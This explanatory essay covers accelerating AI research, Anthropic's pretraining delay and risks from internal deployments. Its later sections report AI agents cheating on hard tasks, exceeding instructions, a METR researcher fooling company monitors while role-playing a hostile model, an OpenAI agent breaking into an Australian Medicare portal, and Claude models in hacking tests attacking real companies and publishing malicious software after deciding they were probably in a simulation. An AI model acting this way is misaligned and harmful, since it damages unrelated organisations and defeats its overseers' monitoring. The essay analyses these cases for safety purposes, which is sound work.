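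- A model's overall ability depends on training computation and on better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
- Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4- to 9-fold.
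- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, however. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

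Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but researchers also use computation to test ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

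If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. On this reading, the loop is weaker and depends on hardware that someone has to buy and install, which gives people another way to slow it. Tadepalli therefore thinks the finding favours rules that restrict research computation.

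Davidson's assessment falls between the two. He thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". Progress doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps. The doubling does not test the more moderate view that hardware will cap the speed-up at several times the present pace.

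Supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that METR measured tasks with clear right answers, where they would expect AI to look best. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". But METR's findings weaken any argument that relies on bottlenecks inside the laboratory. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

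A feedback loop in AI research can speed up without yet causing a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A jump in OpenAI's pretraining

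OpenAI's data seem to show an even sharper acceleration in pretraining. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. With the loss measured in natural logarithms, this means the average probability the models gave to the right continuation grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

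AI may not have caused the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The user treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the fast fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a real feedback loop should keep it going. Results from a few more models would help show which explanation is correct.

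Broader capability indexes also don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better next-word prediction may not bring an equal gain on long tasks. Lower loss is better evidence about the stock than about the chain reaction because, whatever the cause of the gap, each run now leaves a stronger predictor on OpenAI's disks than the old trend would have.

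### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers can choose when to start a pretraining run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay; Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

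The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities has a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff and their AI systems can use the six weeks to find better training methods, which will improve the run that starts in January.

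Amodei also supports a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for legislation would delay it by about two months. Both figures are very uncertain. A waiting period slows the feedback loop each time a better model appears, so it does more than a late start, which holds back one addition to the stock.

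The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's main reason for waiting was to have better protection in place before the new weights exist, much as a reactor's owner would finish the containment before loading fuel. If the company uses the six weeks to block the easiest ways to get at its weights, the delay could reduce the risk considerably even if the model arrives almost as soon as it would have anyway.

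## What an internal deployment can release

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to protect weights that do not exist yet. Once a developer has new weights, it usually uses the model inside the company, and the model's actions can then affect the outside world even if the weights never leak. Agents send requests to outside computers, handle passwords and write programs that other people will run. METR warned in January 2025 that agents used internally could sabotage AI research, copy their own weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade and coerce people into helping them. In the incidents described below, which were simpler, agents that no customer was using broke into other organisations' computers.

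### What the company holds while a model runs

Five parts of an internal deployment affect how much harm it could do to outsiders.

| Part | What it consists of | After the company switches the system off |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the weights enable the model to do | Stays on the disk |
| Copies | Instances of the model running at once | Stop, but staff can restart them from the same file |
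| Computing power | Chips, memory and electricity | The chips sit idle |
| Permissions | Accounts, passwords and rights to use tools | Stay valid until they expire or someone cancels them |
| Outside connections | Routes to the internet, suppliers and customers | Stay open, but no agent uses them |

The number of copies depends mainly on hardware. If a cluster has H chips, each loaded copy of the model occupies h of them, and each loaded copy can work on m tasks at once, then

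agents = (H / h) × m

Developers already train models on clusters of 100,000 chips. A trillion-parameter model barely fits into the memory of eight H200 chips and needs extra memory for every task. If each copy therefore occupies 16 chips, a cluster of that size can hold 6,250 copies. If each copy handles 30 tasks at once, nearly 190,000 agents can work in parallel. The published scenario *AI 2027* has a similar figure: its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a programming agent in early 2027. A real company also needs chips for customers and for training, but a tenth of the cluster could still run about 19,000 agents.

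An agent often gets its permissions from the employee who starts it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that such an agent can usually use the employee's tools, including those that start new jobs in the company's data centres. Most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without asking for approval, though AI companies may be stricter. Some companies guard model weights more closely than other resources. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

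These five parts combine more like the factors in the formula for a nuclear release, where one factor near zero keeps the result small, than like caesium and strontium in a tank, where each adds to the danger. A highly capable model with no outside connection cannot touch a hospital's computers, and a connection is harmless if nothing uses it. A developer can therefore make a deployment much safer by removing connections or permissions, even if the model stays just as capable.

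Only the weights clearly meet the definition of a stored hazard, because they keep their capacity for harm after the system stops. Running agents lose theirs as soon as the power goes off, though staff can switch off only the copies they know about. A large reactor core still gives off 15 megawatts of heat one day after shutdown.

### Whether agents could run without permission

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside AI companies could start running copies that staff did not know about. METR defines such a rogue deployment as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February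 to 16 March 2026.

METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents are capable of, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards. Testing a model by itself can provide some evidence about means and motive, but opportunity depends on the company, so METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models.

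On means, agents did well on tasks where they could easily check their progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they completed software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In a business example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four attempts.

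The evidence of motive came largely from cheating. When agents faced very hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. On one programming task, when METR made it hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, it was told to solve a problem using an older AI model, but the account it was given had no credit left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent short of computing power might take some of the company's to finish a task, without any wish to escape human control. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

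To assess opportunity, METR could draw on a test in which one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He could disable or fool the company's monitoring with modest effort, but METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and plans. The companies' most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so the companies' monitors could read the equivalent of those notes. When Rein asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell 16 effective strategies for defeating the monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, they scored close to chance. He estimated that a hostile model taking many actions would get caught within days or, at most, weeks.

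METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. The agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

"Small" is reassuring in one respect. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could plausibly get enough unwatched computing power to run roughly one copy of a leading model. That is 0.016% of the 6,250 copies in the imaginary cluster, and a nuclear site that released the same share of its caesium would usually have a minor accident. But the size of the first release matters much less if it can multiply, as the virus from Pirbright did. The more important part of METR's finding is therefore that the agents lacked the stealth and judgement to build up from a single copy without getting caught. METR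 expected this protection to weaken substantially within months, and its evidence is now almost nine months old.

METR acknowledges several limits. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether others began and dropped out. Participants could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These limits make the report more likely to understate problems than exaggerate them. But unlike in some of METR's earlier work, the companies had no right to approve the final text, and METR stands by its conclusions.

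### An agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 someone on OpenAI's research team asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

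The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or set up continuing access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. AsiaOne repeats the prime minister's date of 18 July for the break-in, but the tabled documents and other reports place it in June.

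Nobody stopped the agent. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government then closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

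The need for a further action is supposed to give people a chance to intervene, but here they would have had to notice within about an hour. The Australian agencies still had not noticed the break-in when OpenAI told them almost twelve weeks later. An agent copying something irreplaceable, or damaging a system that patients relied on, could have continued for all that time.

The last human decision was to assign the agent an ordinary research task, and Marles said it "wasn't asked to" break in. Supporters of the use-only answer can fairly reply that somebody had still put the agent to use and connected it to the internet, and that the portal was badly protected. Marles compared the portal to something behind a low fence. But OpenAI, the developer, was using the agent internally, and the people whose government was affected were not its customers in this matter.

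It is less clear whether the incident counts as internal use or testing. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research team was using the agent for internet research, which sounds like internal use. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, assumed that the research had a commercial purpose. However, the review that uncovered the case covered evaluation and training runs. Developers may distinguish between internal use and testing in their paperwork, but the distinction did not change the effect on the portal.

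### Claude models that reached real systems

The second group of incidents came from testing. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well the model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text. In four of these exercises, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a route open. All four ran in environments built by the security company Irregular, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models.

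Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found. Anthropic (2026) added the fourth in September, in a longer study of why the models behaved as they did.

| Model | What it reached | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of unrelated third parties | Tried eight times to abort the task, but could not |
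| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's passwords and several hundred rows of its live data | Continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed its malicious software, and one security company's database | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Another company's application, files and cloud accounts | Stopped after recognising a real company |

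Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic considered the most serious damage in the first three cases. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company. When the model could not reach the fictional target, it found the real company online and attacked it, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

Mythos 5 worked out that its fictional target would install a certain piece of software from PyPI, the public library most Python programmers use, and that nobody had yet published anything under that name. It published a malicious program under the name. PyPI's security systems removed the program within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. One leaked its passwords, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The shared library spread one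 action to many organisations, much as CrowdStrike's update had, though on a tiny scale.

Each run involved a single copy of Claude working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A person would have had time to step in several times, but nobody was watching live. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and found the first three cases the next day. The earliest of those three dated from April, and the Opus 4.6 case dated from January. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

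Such behaviour was rare enough to escape ordinary checks. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. That search missed the Opus 4.6 run, so Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records of many kinds of model activity and found no other case as serious.

### Who took the further action

These incidents are weaker evidence than the Medicare breach that an agent will turn to hacking by itself, because people had told Claude to attack something. They had also left the internet connected and failed to specify which computers were part of the exercise. But the models themselves chose the real companies as targets.

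Anthropic at first treated the cases mainly as operational failures. The models had been told there was no internet, so they arguably had reason to think real systems were simulated. By September the company had changed its view, and it now attributes the cases to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real system. They answered yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This gap is the best evidence that its reasoning was biased. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the program on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that it was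 probably in a simulation and continued.

The company also replayed parts of the record with small changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge this, but barely changed what it did. An unmistakable statement that a computer was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. An instruction given at the start of a 30-hour task may therefore be a poor barrier by the end.

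The internal research model looks better because it stopped itself, but the replays suggest that this was partly luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that the attack was still going after n actions would be

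(1 − 0.055)^(n/10)

This gives 57% after 100 actions and 6% after 500. If the decisions depend on one another, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

A simple change to the instructions seems to help. The research model searched for other targets after its assigned machine shut down automatically at 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four steps every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 first tried to quit when it could no longer reach its target, but it had no means of doing so, which engineers would recognise as a missing fail-safe.

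Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were involved. The company has published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Some methods are also uncertain because Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify thousands of responses.

### What the barriers did

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that limiting an AI system's access is more practical than relying on its goals. But access controls failed in these incidents because two companies thought the environments were closed, and an open connection went unnoticed for months.

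Isolation can fail even when engineers set it up properly. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

Anthropic tested whether its other safeguards would have worked if they had been running. The filters on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents, and new monitors that can halt an agent immediately caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated, the same error that led to the attack.

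Newer models behave better, though how much better is hard to say. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where their reasoning described the situation as simulated, as it was. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work.

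None of these incidents caused catastrophic harm. The Medicare breach exposed figures that the government did not consider sensitive, and the Claude models damaged or copied the data of a few companies. No agent in Anthropic's four cases worked with other agents, pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done. The incidents show that a model with no outside users can harm unrelated organisations and that months can pass before anyone notices, but not that this harm could grow as large as a reactor accident's.

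### A small stock behind weak barriers

A facility can be safe because it holds little that could do harm, or because strong barriers surround what it holds. Three Mile Island held an enormous amount of radioactive material, and its containment kept almost all of it in. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) suggests that Anthropic's safety depended on holding little that could do harm, rather than on strong barriers.

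Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

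In nuclear terms, safety came from a small stock rather than strong barriers. This is real safety, and the kind Kletz recommended. But a chemical company that reduces its stock of cyclohexane intends to keep it low, whereas an AI developer is trying to increase its stock as fast as it can. Anthropic's progress is speeding up, so a judgement that depends on the limits of July's models needs renewing with each new model.

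A reactor's owner can also measure how much caesium the core contains, but METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher level of risk. An AI company's stored hazard could therefore outgrow its barriers before anyone outside the company, or perhaps inside it, noticed.

By late November, some employees evidently thought this was already happening. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

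This is weaker evidence than METR's reviews, because "hard to control" could describe anything from a model that ignores some instructions to one that repeatedly escapes its test environment. But the employees are well placed to know, and they are concerned about models newer than those METR assessed in July. If Axios is right, the limits on capability that METR relied on may already have weakened.

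Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic's point about internal models, since no customer was involved in the Medicare breach or in any of the four Claude cases. Withholding a model would prevent customers from misusing it, but it would also give outside researchers and users fewer chances to discover how the model behaves, while the company's own agents kept using it every day.
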